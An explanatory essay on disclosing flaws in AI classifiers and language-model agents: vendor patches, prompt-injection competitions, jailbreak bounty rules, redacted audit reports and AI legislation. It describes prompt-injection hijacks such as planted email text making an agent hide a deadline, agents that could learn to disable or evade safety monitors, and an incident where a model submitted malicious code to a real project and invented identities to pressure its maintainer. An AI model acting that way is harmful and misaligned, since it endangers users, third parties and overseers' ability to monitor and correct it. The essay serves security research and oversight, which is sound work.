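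Skylight described the general weakness and its success rate but withheld the specific material an attacker would need to copy the result, so that Cylance could repair the product first. It gave Cylance the technical details after publication.

On 21 July, three days after the blog post, BlackBerry Cylance (2019) announced that it had corrected the scoring on its own servers and would send new software to customers' computers within a few days. The company disputed that the attack was universal and said the attack got past one component of the product in certain circumstances. SecurityWeek's *BlackBerry Cylance Downplays, Patches Antivirus Bypass* reports that the company had begun investigating immediately.

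CERT/CC published its note on 1 August. Skylight released the withheld material at a conference on 7 September, 51 days after its first post. Skylight said the attack still worked on Cylance's home edition that day. Cylance had told Skylight that the business edition was fixed, but Skylight could not check because it had no access to that edition.

The 51 days were slightly longer than CERT/CC's normal deadline. Cylance had enough time to protect the companies that used its business product, if its account is right, but not the people who used the home edition. Those users were worse off after 7 September because attackers no longer had to find the material themselves. Skylight wrote that other examples worked just as well as the one it had kept secret, so withholding it may have delayed a determined attacker only a little.

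### How much the three-day repair fixed

Ashkenazy and Permeh had disagreed about how long a repair would take. Permeh told Vice that retraining would be quick once he knew the details. Ashkenazy expected that Cylance could soon block the specific attack, but that correcting the underlying bias would require choosing new features, retraining the model and testing it thoroughly. He argued that the bias existed because the model had previously raised false alarms about harmless programs of this kind.

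Cylance's repair added checks for tampering, changed the model to detect when some features had too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. In its note, the CERT Coordination Center still advised customers to use other protection as well, since it was unclear whether the patch would stop similar attacks. The center thought the remaining features almost certainly left enough room for such attacks. It based this on experience with neural networks in other fields, such as face recognition, not on tests of the repaired product.

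Outsiders have trouble checking whether a vendor's repair works. Cattell and colleagues point out that many commercial models run as online services whose users can't tell which version they are using, and that nobody can reproduce a problem after the vendor has changed the model. A vendor can announce a repair within days, but independent researchers need access to the new version to test whether it resists a modified attack. With KataGo, researchers could download each new network and show that modified attacks still worked.

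### From classifiers to agents

To fool a spam filter or malware detector, an attacker only has to change one email or file. An agent may recover from one bad choice, so an attacker may need to interfere at a particular moment or keep interfering. The developer also has more to test after repairing an agent, because a different action at one step can change every situation that follows.

Other lessons carry over. The Cylance weakness resembles the hospital robot's reliance on yellow tape, since both models learned to depend on a feature that usually accompanied the right answer and that an outsider could supply.

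Vendors of both kinds of system also need similar reports. Cattell and colleagues observe that everyone expects a spam filter to make mistakes, so a report of one misclassified email is of little use to its developer, while a report of an easy and repeatable way around the filter is valuable. Similarly, a report that an agent lost one game is less useful than a report of a repeatable way to beat it. The report a developer most needs is therefore often close to instructions for an attack, and a finder who removes the dangerous parts before sending it may also remove what the developer needs to reproduce the problem.

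### Who could act, and whether they needed the details

| | CyberBattleSim | Proofpoint | Cylance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of system | Agent in a simulator | Spam classifier | Malware classifier |
| Who could act | Microsoft, or anyone with the code | Customers, by changing settings | Cylance; customers could add other protection |
| Warning before publication | Not reported | Not reported | None |
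| Time from publication to the vendor's remedy | Not reported | At least 205 days | 3 days for scoring on Cylance's servers; home edition still vulnerable after 51 |

Researchers who had trained agents on CyberBattleSim's original rewards needed to know about the errors, because those agents would make the simulated intruder look weaker than it could be. Microsoft could have corrected the errors without anyone publishing them, but publishing everything did no harm in this case.

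Proofpoint's customers had to change their own settings, so they needed to know that outsiders could collect the scores and how to stop it. A short advisory could explain this without the scored emails or the code for a copy of the model. Publishing the emails and code made the attack easier, but it also let others check that the attack was possible. Without the talk and the code, there might have been no CVE entry for Proofpoint to answer.

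Cylance could patch its product automatically, so customers would have received the fix even if they had never heard of the weakness. The publicity may have made the company work faster, but nobody can know how it would have treated a private report. Customers still needed a warning if CERT/CC was right that similar attacks would remain possible, because they would have to add other defences and were unlikely to pay for them without knowing that the detector could fail in this way. The note gave them that warning without revealing the material Skylight was withholding.

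Some weaknesses have no vendor who could fix them. CERT/CC has also published a note on gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, because models trained with it can be made to misclassify their inputs. Nobody owns gradient descent, and no known way of using it avoids the problem. Spring and colleagues scored this weakness on the usual severity scale and got the maximum of 10, which they thought reflected the scale more than the danger. A finder who learns that an agent fails for such a general reason can warn the companies that use the agent, but can't expect any one of them to remove the cause.

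## Reporting flaws in language-model agents

A language-model agent takes instructions in ordinary language and carries them out with tools such as a web browser, an email account or a code editor. These agents read text that strangers wrote, which exposes them to prompt injection, where instructions hidden in a web page or an email can make the agent act for an attacker instead of its user.

If the hospital adds such an agent to read the pharmacy's email and tell the delivery robot where to go, the thief can try sending the pharmacy an email instead of laying tape in a corridor.

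### Reasoning, internal activity and written accounts

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. If the pharmacy's agent displayed this text, someone might read, "The request is marked urgent, so I will skip the order number." A manager would treat that as a bug, but a thief could exploit it by marking the next email urgent. An importance map takes some expertise to produce, but anyone can read this explanation off a screen.

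*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers of leading models typically don't show users the raw chain of thought. In March, OpenAI (2026) launched a bounty programme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws, including outputs that reveal proprietary information about a model's reasoning. The same category covers other company secrets, so OpenAI may be guarding against competitors as much as attackers.

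An agent's own account of its behaviour can also be false. Dziemian and colleagues warn that a hijacked model may hide what happened and invent a plausible reason for what it did. A researcher can write a more reliable account of why the agent obeyed the attacker by comparing successful attacks with failed ones. Both the developer and anyone who wants to repeat the attack need to know why some attempts succeeded and others failed.

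Researchers can also analyse a language model's internal activity, as Wang and colleagues did with KataGo. Published analyses of this kind have helped people weaken refusals in open-weight models. Anyone can download these models' weights, and developers cannot recall the downloaded copies.

### Government tests of ChatGPT Agent

In July 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, looked for security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that browses websites and operates a computer for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the tests. CAISI's team had early access to the system, which helped them learn how it was built, and they later attacked the released product.

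A team found two new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, with help from the agent itself. In certain circumstances, a skilled attacker could have taken remote control of the computer systems the agent was using in that session and impersonated the user on other websites where the user had logged in. At first the team thought the product's other protections made the flaws useless to attackers, but it then combined the flaws with a hijack of the agent in a proof of concept that worked about half the time. The team told OpenAI immediately, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

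OpenAI announced this on 12 September, about two months after the tests. It described the damage an attacker could have done and the success rate, but not the method. Users didn't have to install anything, because OpenAI could change the product on its own servers.

In May, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had begun a different set of tests, in which it tried to get past the safeguards that stop people from using ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 for biological misuse. OpenAI gave it unreleased versions of the safeguards, models with some restrictions removed, and access to the chain of thought of its safety monitors, which are separate models that watch for dangerous content. Reading a monitor's chain of thought may show testers why an attempt failed, which an ordinary attacker can't see.

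OpenAI gave the testers this access to help them find vulnerabilities more efficiently, and reported that the testers found some failures that malicious users would have had much more trouble finding. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* also credits the non-public tools and details. This is good evidence that displayed reasoning can help an attacker, but it doesn't show how much. The testers had several other advantages, including protection from account bans, and nobody repeated the tests without the chain of thought. Wu and colleagues could measure what their explanation added because they changed nothing else.

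UK AISI's team sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Depending on the report, OpenAI changed its software, changed how it enforced its policies, or trained its classifiers further. The two teams met about once a week until at least August. By the end, finding a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards across a wide range of requests, required sophisticated techniques. The search also set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before the method was ready.

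### What OpenAI could fix in a day

CAISI's attack needed both the software flaws and the hijack, so removing either would stop it. If the hijack worked half the time and the software flaws could be exploited whenever it did, repairing the software would cut the attack's success rate from 50% to zero, but an attacker could still hijack the agent half the time.

OpenAI did not say which part it repaired. It was probably the software, because one business day is enough to correct code but leaves little time to retrain and test a large model. The model certainly remained susceptible after the repair. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), published that December, describes the company still looking for new ways to hijack its browser agent and patching them. The Decoder reports that OpenAI admitted the same month that prompt injection may never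 be fully solved.

In June 2026 the security company Zenity reported an attack called AgentForger to OpenAI. The attack used a hidden agent that received instructions by email and had access to services the victim had already connected. According to SecurityWeek, OpenAI accepted the report within a day and fixed the flaw within days.

Publishing the whole chain after the software flaw is repaired may still give attackers a working hijack, which they can combine with the next flaw. It would be safer to publish the software flaw in full and describe the hijack only in general terms.

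### How often hijacks succeed in 2026

Dziemian and colleagues ran a large public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. To win, a participant usually had to make the agent do something harmful and keep it from telling the user. In one scenario, a user asks which emails are urgent. An attacker has planted text instructing the agent to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary, so the user sees an ordinary summary and misses the deadline.

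Every model failed some of the time. Participants succeeded in 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dziemian and colleagues consider their results an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because participants saw the conversation in advance and knew which action to aim for. However, the percentages include every failed experiment, whereas an attacker who has finished experimenting would use only the text that worked.

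Developers have since published results for newer models. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives OpenAI's figures from August. The Decoder reported the figures for Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

| Model | Test | Attacker's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding setting, 200 attempts | 0% |
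| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, first attempt, no extra safeguards | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same, by the 200th attempt | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same, with safeguards | 57.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Attacks typed directly into the chat | about 0.05% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Instructions hidden in content the agent reads | 3.77% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | General test by the security firm Gray Swan, 15 attempts | 5.5% |
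| Claude Opus 5 | The same Gray Swan test | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Web browsing, 129 scenarios | 0% |

The tests differ too much to rank the companies, but newer models are harder to hijack. Attacks in the Gray Swan test succeeded less than half as often against Opus 5 as against Opus 4.8. In September, OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol.

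About a fifth of the attacks on Opus 4.6 still failed after 200 attempts. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, almost none would have failed, so some situations must be much harder to exploit than others. An explanation that showed which situations were easier could save an attacker many attempts.

Attackers may discover a hijack even if nobody discloses it. OpenAI has built an automated attacker, GPT-Red, and tested it against GPT-5.1 on an internal copy of the competition. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. Outsiders don't have GPT-Red, but if they build something similar, they will rediscover hijacks quickly, and keeping a hijack secret will protect users for less time.

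### Programmes for reporting safeguard bypasses

Much of the debate about disclosure concerns jailbreaks rather than hijacks, in which a third party turns the agent against its user. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get past the developer's safeguards, so those at risk are usually people other than the user.

In September 2025, NCSC and UK AISI published *From bugs to bypasses*, a post on how far security practice could help with these safeguards. Professional Security reports that they suggested principles for Safeguard Bypass Bounty Programmes and Safeguard Bypass Disclosure Programmes. The principles drew partly on UK AISI's experience of judging an earlier hijacking competition.

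Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* summarises the advice. A programme should define its scope clearly, so that participants know what counts as success. The developer should review its own system and deal with the weaknesses it finds before inviting outsiders. Each report should be easy to track and reproduce, for example with a unique ID and tools for copying and sharing an attempt. Flaws in a language model are harder to reproduce than those in most software because the model can respond differently to the same text.

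The two agencies warned that sorting reports could take a lot of work, that developers need good basic security first, and that a programme alone doesn't make a model safer. They left several hard questions open, including how public a programme should be, how to judge severity without knowing where someone will use the model, and what to do about attacks that work on several companies' models.

### What developers let researchers publish

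A year later, companies differ on how public a programme should be, and their rules vary by type of flaw. The table combines the companies' own rules with the comparison in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026).

| Type of report | Publication by the researcher |
|---|---|
| Software flaw at OpenAI | After a fix or sufficient mitigation, on an agreed timeline |
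| Software flaw at Anthropic | After written confirmation from Anthropic |
| Jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 for cyberattacks | Allowed once the researcher has coordinated timing with Anthropic |
| Jailbreak for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, at OpenAI or Anthropic | Only with express consent, under a secrecy agreement |
| Jailbreak at Google, Meta or SpaceXAI | No dedicated disclosure programme |

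OpenAI's policy on assigning CVE numbers to flaws in its software (OpenAI, 2025) excludes jailbreaks and other model behaviour, and OpenAI generally doesn't reserve numbers for flaws on its own servers. An attack like CAISI's could therefore leave no entry in the public CVE list.

OpenAI takes reports of hijacks through a separate route, its March 2026 bounty programme, which accepts them only if the hijack works at least 50% of the time. CAISI's attack would barely have met that threshold. A threshold like this excludes reports that staff can't reproduce, but also attacks that would be worth using to a criminal. If an email hijacked the pharmacy's agent 10% of the time, a thief who sent 20 would have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once, assuming the attempts were independent.

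In its May 2026 rules, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish, but asks them not to reveal even that a flaw exists until it gives written permission. It sets no deadline for giving that permission. It says researchers are free to report similar flaws to other organisations. This programme doesn't cover jailbreaks, which researchers are supposed to report by email.

Both companies give themselves more freedom to disclose flaws they find in other people's products than they give researchers who report flaws in theirs. Anthropic aims to publish details after 30 days for serious flaws and 45 days for others, though a patch or a compelling security reason can change the date. OpenAI does not commit to a strict timeline but may inform government agencies or the public without the vendor's consent. Neither company gives researchers a comparable right to publish if a repair takes too long.

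### The case that jailbreak disclosure is failing

Rich Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave argue that someone who finds a dangerous jailbreak often has no safe place to report it. Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, a non-profit in AI safety research, and Gleave, who led the experiments with simulated wrestlers, now runs FAR.AI.

In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed the safety address of xAI, now SpaceXAI, about a universal jailbreak. The email included redacted evidence that the model had given clear instructions for a chemical weapon, but Barton-Cooper received only an automatic reply. Google relies on reporting tools inside its products, such as a thumbs-down button. Users can complain about an answer with these tools, but they have nowhere to explain the method that produced it.

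Google argues that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines, so a disclosure programme is the wrong tool. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defences can use a few examples to block a whole class of jailbreaks. Both could be right, as with the Go-playing program KataGo, where repairs stopped known attacks but not new variants. Even a narrow repair is useful if it stops people who can only copy attacks they find online.

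OpenAI and Anthropic have programmes for reporting weapons-related jailbreaks, but a researcher has to apply, be accepted and sign a secrecy agreement. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks the company has already fixed, and OpenAI's covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications. It is unclear whether a participant may warn another developer whose model has the same flaw. Some researchers refuse to sign and instead post their jailbreaks on social media, where attackers can use them before any developer has responded.

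Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that some secrecy is necessary, but they want agreements that keep full prompts and harmful answers confidential while letting researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable deadline. Researchers would also be free to inform governments and other affected developers. Gleave has an interest in better terms for testers because FAR.AI tests models as a business, but the restrictions he and Barton-Cooper object to are in the companies' own published rules.

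They also suspect that fear of lawsuits keeps some companies silent, because acknowledging a report creates a record that could later help someone prove negligence. This is plausible, but an understaffed safety team would also explain the silence.

### Who decides how serious a jailbreak is

Developers also grade the reports they receive, often by criteria they don't publish. A company that advertises how well its model resists attack has a reason to rate a successful attack as less serious than it is.

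Anthropic has published a draft scale for cyber jailbreaks, developed with partners in Project Glasswing. It runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical) and sums scores for how much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily attackers can find it. The first score is close to attacker uplift, and a jailbreak that scores zero on it is rated 0 overall.

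The score can change while the model's behaviour stays the same. In one of Anthropic's examples, a hypothetical jailbreak makes a model find Log4Shell, a software flaw from December 2021. The jailbreak would have been serious then, because no other tool could find the flaw. Today every scanner detects it, so the same jailbreak would add nothing to what existing tools can do.

Publication can also raise the score. A jailbreak gets the maximum score for ease of discovery once it is public, and zero if a trusted researcher keeps it confidential. This makes sense as a measure of danger, but a researcher who publishes a jailbreak to make a developer take it seriously also makes it more dangerous. The developer can still do the scoring, so the conflict of interest remains. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want published criteria and, ideally, an appeal to an independent expert.

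### A flaw that many models share

In the competition, the same general strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several model families. Dziemian and colleagues take this as a sign of a basic weakness in how models follow instructions. Participants could adapt an attack that worked on one model for use on another, which may make attacks seem to transfer more naturally than they do, but the researchers also tested attacks across all 13 models themselves.

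Suppose a researcher finds a way to hijack agents from five developers and reports it to only one developer, which fixes it in a week. Users of the other four agents are still exposed, and their developers may not know about the flaw. If the researcher then publishes, as coordinated disclosure would normally allow, attackers get a method that works on four products. The publication date therefore has to depend on all five repairs. Even after those repairs, people running older copies of an open-weight model would have to update or protect those copies themselves.

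The first developer to receive a report is unlikely to warn other affected developers, because recipients don't pass reports on by default. A separate Anthropic programme handled vulnerability reports until May 2026, and Anthropic (2026) told participants to file a report with each affected organisation.

Filing all those reports takes effort. Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations and compared 12 reporting systems, whose forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Only three of the systems let reporters stay anonymous, while nine allowed public disclosure and eight coordinated with other organisations. The nine include OpenAI's and Anthropic's programmes for software vulnerabilities, so the figure doesn't contradict the complaint about secrecy agreements for jailbreaks. OpenAI's form for reporting harmful content doesn't provide for public disclosure.

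The experts who receive reports said they need to know whether the finder has already published the flaw or is about to, because that determines how urgent a report is. Only the CERT/CC and Google forms include this question.

### One report for many recipients

FLARE-AI, the open-source tool that Longpre and colleagues built, lets a finder send one form, with six required fields, to several recipients. After the finder names the affected models, the tool suggests developers, security agencies and databases, and the finder chooses which of them receive the report. By default the tool stores nothing on a central server, so a finder can also download the report and send it privately.

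Sending a report to more recipients makes a leak more likely. If each had an independent 2% chance of leaking it, the risk would be 2% with one recipient and about 18% with ten. The added risk may be worth accepting if all ten can protect users, but a public database of incidents can't repair anything, so it could receive the report after the developers have finished. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that collecting flaw reports in one place could attract attackers, and that smaller developers may have trouble connecting to the system. They tested early versions with security researchers but have not yet measured whether the tool makes repairs faster.

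Barton-Cooper and Gleave go further and propose an independent clearing house for jailbreaks, much like CERT/CC, which coordinates reports about ordinary software. It would grade each report, notify every affected developer and the relevant governments at the same time, and keep the report secret for a limited period. It would then help the researcher publish, and would itself release statistics on how long each developer took. This arrangement would stop the first developer to receive a report from deciding for everyone else. However, the developers would pay for the rewards, so the clearing house would need some protection against losing their funding if it graded harshly.

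Dziemian and colleagues have already restricted disclosure of the attacks from their competition. CAISI and UK AISI receive everything. Each partner developer receives the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models. Other researchers can download the test environment without most of the attack texts. They can also ask the organisers to run the full set of 2,679 selected attacks on a model, which lets them learn how vulnerable it is without receiving the attacks.

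A developer could still miss an attack that participants tried only on a competitor's closed model. The paper lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta among the partners but not Google, whose model did worst, so it is unclear whether Google received the results for its model.

The public can download 95 successful attacks on Qwen, an open-weight model from Alibaba. The researchers chose attacks that had failed against every closed model they tested, which protects users of those models. Anyone running an agent on the same version of Qwen lacks that protection and would have to change models or add their own defences.

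## Audit reports with restricted parts

A restricted audit report, like the results of the hijacking competition, gives the public less information than it gives a few chosen recipients. Readers of the public version have to trust the reviewer about whatever is missing.

Readers of the public version of an audit report can seldom tell how much the missing parts matter. In October 2026, however, three reviewers who had read the private version of a report by Anthropic described how it had changed their judgement.

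### Two versions of one risk report

Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses whether the company's models could cause a catastrophe. One section covers misalignment, where a model acts on aims its developer did not intend. It focuses on agents that Anthropic's own staff use, because Anthropic considers catastrophic harm from customers' use less likely.

Anthropic rated this risk "low" rather than "very low". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company cited recent incidents in cybersecurity tests, although it thought its arguments probably still supported "very low".

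The public version of the report describes in some detail the automated monitors Anthropic uses to check what its internal agents do. Roughly half of the text that agents handle passes through one main monitor. A second stage removes false alarms and sends researchers about 50 records a week to read. Anthropic also admits that the monitoring misses some agents and that there are simple ways to disable it. It left these methods out of the public version to keep them out of search engines and future models' training data.

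The possible attacker here is the agent itself. A later Claude model could come across a description of what the monitors miss during training or in a web search and use it to avoid being caught, whereas a thief has to read the hospital robot's importance map and then go to the corridor.

### What METR concluded

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is by METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. The reviewers made minor changes after Anthropic commented, and kept all their conclusions.

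Their best guess was that, as Anthropic claimed, the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models not being capable enough to do such harm, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and training, so their conclusion becomes less reassuring as the models improve. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

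The reviewers also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, which led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would have judged the monitoring too favourably, even though that version described gaps.

As an invented example of how this can happen, suppose monitors read half of what the agents do, and the public evidence suggests that they catch 80% of the serious misbehaviour they read. They would then catch 40% of all serious misbehaviour. If the private examples suggest that they catch only 50% of the serious misbehaviour they read, that share falls to 25%. It could be close to zero for an agent that knows how to switch the monitors off.

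By publishing this judgement, METR informed readers that the monitoring was weaker than it looked. It did not disclose anything an agent could use, such as which situations the monitoring missed or how to get past it.

### Evidence withheld from competitors

Anthropic had other reasons for secrecy in the section on how much AI speeds up its own research. In the public version, it wrote that AI had sped up this work significantly, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its best estimate there was just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that it might plausibly have passed two overall. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private figures and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

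In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The fuller wording about the speed-up seems unlikely to have helped anyone attack an agent, but it would have helped lawmakers and investors judge how close the company was to its own limit.

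METR carried out this review as part of a larger study of the same question, and published both on 5 November. Between August and October, Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training data and interviews with researchers. Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team had found most informative.

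Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check. The explanation is plausible, and a company that thinks AI is advancing dangerously fast may consider such redactions a safety measure. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the industry to slow down. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its rivals, and outsiders can't tell which reason mattered more.

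Anthropic could have vetoed the October review but removed nothing from it. It had less formal power over the November study, where METR controlled the methods and conclusions, yet it removed most of the best evidence. The right to redact matters most when a reviewer has seen something the developer badly wants to keep confidential.

### A failure explained in public

Three days after METR's October review, UK AISI and Anthropic each published an analysis of a different failure, with its causes.

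In July 2026 UK AISI was testing how well seven models could attack a simulated computer network. According to its *Incident Report*, an agent acted against real people or organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions. In the most serious case, the agent submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and invented identities to press a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI found no evidence of harm.

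UK AISI published its first account of the causes a week after discovering the incident. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks, and it had no monitoring designed to watch the runs live. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the rules. The mistake was only part of the explanation, because the agent also went beyond the task in runs where it had the instructions it needed. UK AISI admitted it had been too slow to reconsider open internet access as models became more capable.

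In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then repeated the test in simulation to look for causes in the model. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated people. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. AISI (2026) reports that telling the model its target was a real person with no part in the test did not reduce the rate of attacks. Models from other developers showed similar but weaker results.

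This matters to anyone who monitors an agent by reading its reasoning, because a monitor that accepts "these people are simulated" as an excuse would let a real attack through.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers the nine runs in which Mythos 5 went beyond the test. Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". In August, Anthropic had already blamed this incident and some incidents of its own on poor operational security and on the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

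The two organisations disagree about why newer Claude models behave better, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Better training could explain the improvement, but so could a greater awareness of being tested. UK AISI found that the newer models attacked less and said more often that they were being tested. Outsiders can compare the evidence for each explanation because both analyses are public, but they can't examine the monitoring examples that Anthropic withheld.

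UK AISI kept some details private. The public summary doesn't name the project or the maintainer, and outsiders can't repeat the test exactly because the models aren't sold in the configuration UK AISI used. Before publishing, UK AISI informed GitHub, the code-sharing site where the agent had acted, and worked with the company to remove what the agent had left there and notify the users the agent had contacted.

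The AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn, quoted in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, thought UK AISI was right to disclose the incident. Publishing the causes was fairly safe because the attack had already failed and UK AISI no longer allows internet access by default in such tests. Anthropic would have taken a greater risk by publishing the gaps in its monitors, because some may still have been unfixed.

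### What the law lets developers leave out

METR saw Anthropic's private material because Anthropic agreed to show it. Several laws now require developers to disclose some of what they know to the public or to officials.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most capable models to publish a safety framework and a report on each new model. Developers may redact these documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. If they do, they must say what kind of information they removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the full text for five years.

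Readers therefore learn roughly what is missing and why. But the developer decides what to remove, and SB 53 allows removals to protect trade secrets as well as public safety. The Act also doesn't require an independent audit, so it's possible that nobody outside the company has read the missing text.

California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and to send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. It exempts both from the state's public-records law. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, but gives them only 72 hours to report an incident. These deadlines do little to get a weakness reported when an auditor finds it before it causes an incident.

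From 2028, Illinois's SB 315 will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, which could cover exploitable weaknesses in deployed agents. Unlike a review by METR, the audit will not be optional. How much the public learns will still depend on what the audit's readers are allowed to repeat.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats disclosure to officials differently from disclosure to the public. Companies sign it voluntarily to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories whose models could cause large-scale harm send their safety framework and a detailed report on each model to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises them. The model report includes any available reports by outside evaluators and at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. For an agent, a sample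 can be a record of the steps it took, which an official can use to start working out why the agent failed.

The public gets only summaries of these documents, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. The company may remove anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. Someone harmed by an agent does not get the full report through this process, and any right they have to an explanation comes from other laws.

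### What restricted access achieves and what it costs

Reviewers with private access can find problems that outsiders could not. In February and March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks trying to defeat Anthropic's monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since patched. Anthropic probably would not have allowed this if METR had insisted on publishing every method that worked.

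Access also lets reviewers find mistakes in a developer's reasoning. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* covers an earlier report, from February 2026. METR had extra non-public material and concluded that the report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk. METR also found that Anthropic had miscounted an answer in a staff survey and expected the company to revise the public version (METR, 2026).

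Restricting part of an audit report can withhold details that people need to protect themselves. Suppose an auditor discovers that a hospital delivery robot relies on yellow tape to navigate, and tells only the manufacturer, one hospital and the regulator. A second hospital with the same robot reads only that the audit found "one serious navigation fault". It can't cover the tape at its own junctions, because it doesn't know that the tape matters. If the manufacturer needs six months to retrain the robot, the second hospital remains exposed throughout that time to any thief who has discovered the weakness by watching the robot.

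This drawback is smaller for Anthropic's monitors, which no customer can repair. Customers, lawmakers and investors mostly need to know how well the monitors work so they can decide how far to trust the company, and an accurate overall judgement would give them most of that. The second hospital needs to know the triggering situation, so a restricted report is of little use to it unless the hospital is one of the recipients.

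Developers could also use redactions to hide embarrassing facts. Anthropic's public report does include some embarrassing facts, which counts against the idea that the company simply removes whatever makes it look bad. For example, one heading in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* is about unmonitored and unrestricted agents that had access to sensitive resources. But Mowshowitz's trust presumes that Anthropic did not silently leave out something worse, and only someone who has read the private version can check that.

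### How independent the auditor is

The public's trust in a restricted report therefore depends on the auditor. METR accepts no payment for its assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, though companies have given it access to their models and free use of them.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts staff from AI laboratories. Gyges compares this with financial auditing, where people with such ties would probably have to withdraw, and adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can end METR's access at any time. Gyges was responding to Amodei's promise that Anthropic would give evaluators such as METR continuing access similar to an employee's.

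METR's published verdicts give some reason to doubt that these ties make it lenient. It found one Anthropic report inadequately supported and another far from adequate for ruling out misalignment. The threat of losing access is harder to dismiss because it could affect which questions a reviewer asks without leaving a trace in the review. In a 2025 review, METR also had to take many of Anthropic's answers on trust, and it acknowledged that its methods would not withstand a developer who tried to game them.

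When the law requires an audit, as in Illinois, a developer can't credibly threaten to end all outside review. But the auditor still has an incentive to please the developer if the developer can choose a different auditor next year.

Anthropic also let a copy of Mythos 5 read internal messages, documents and code, and then asked it to review the risk report. This reviewer had very wide access but no independence, because Mythos 5 was one of the models the report assessed.

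### Rules for redaction

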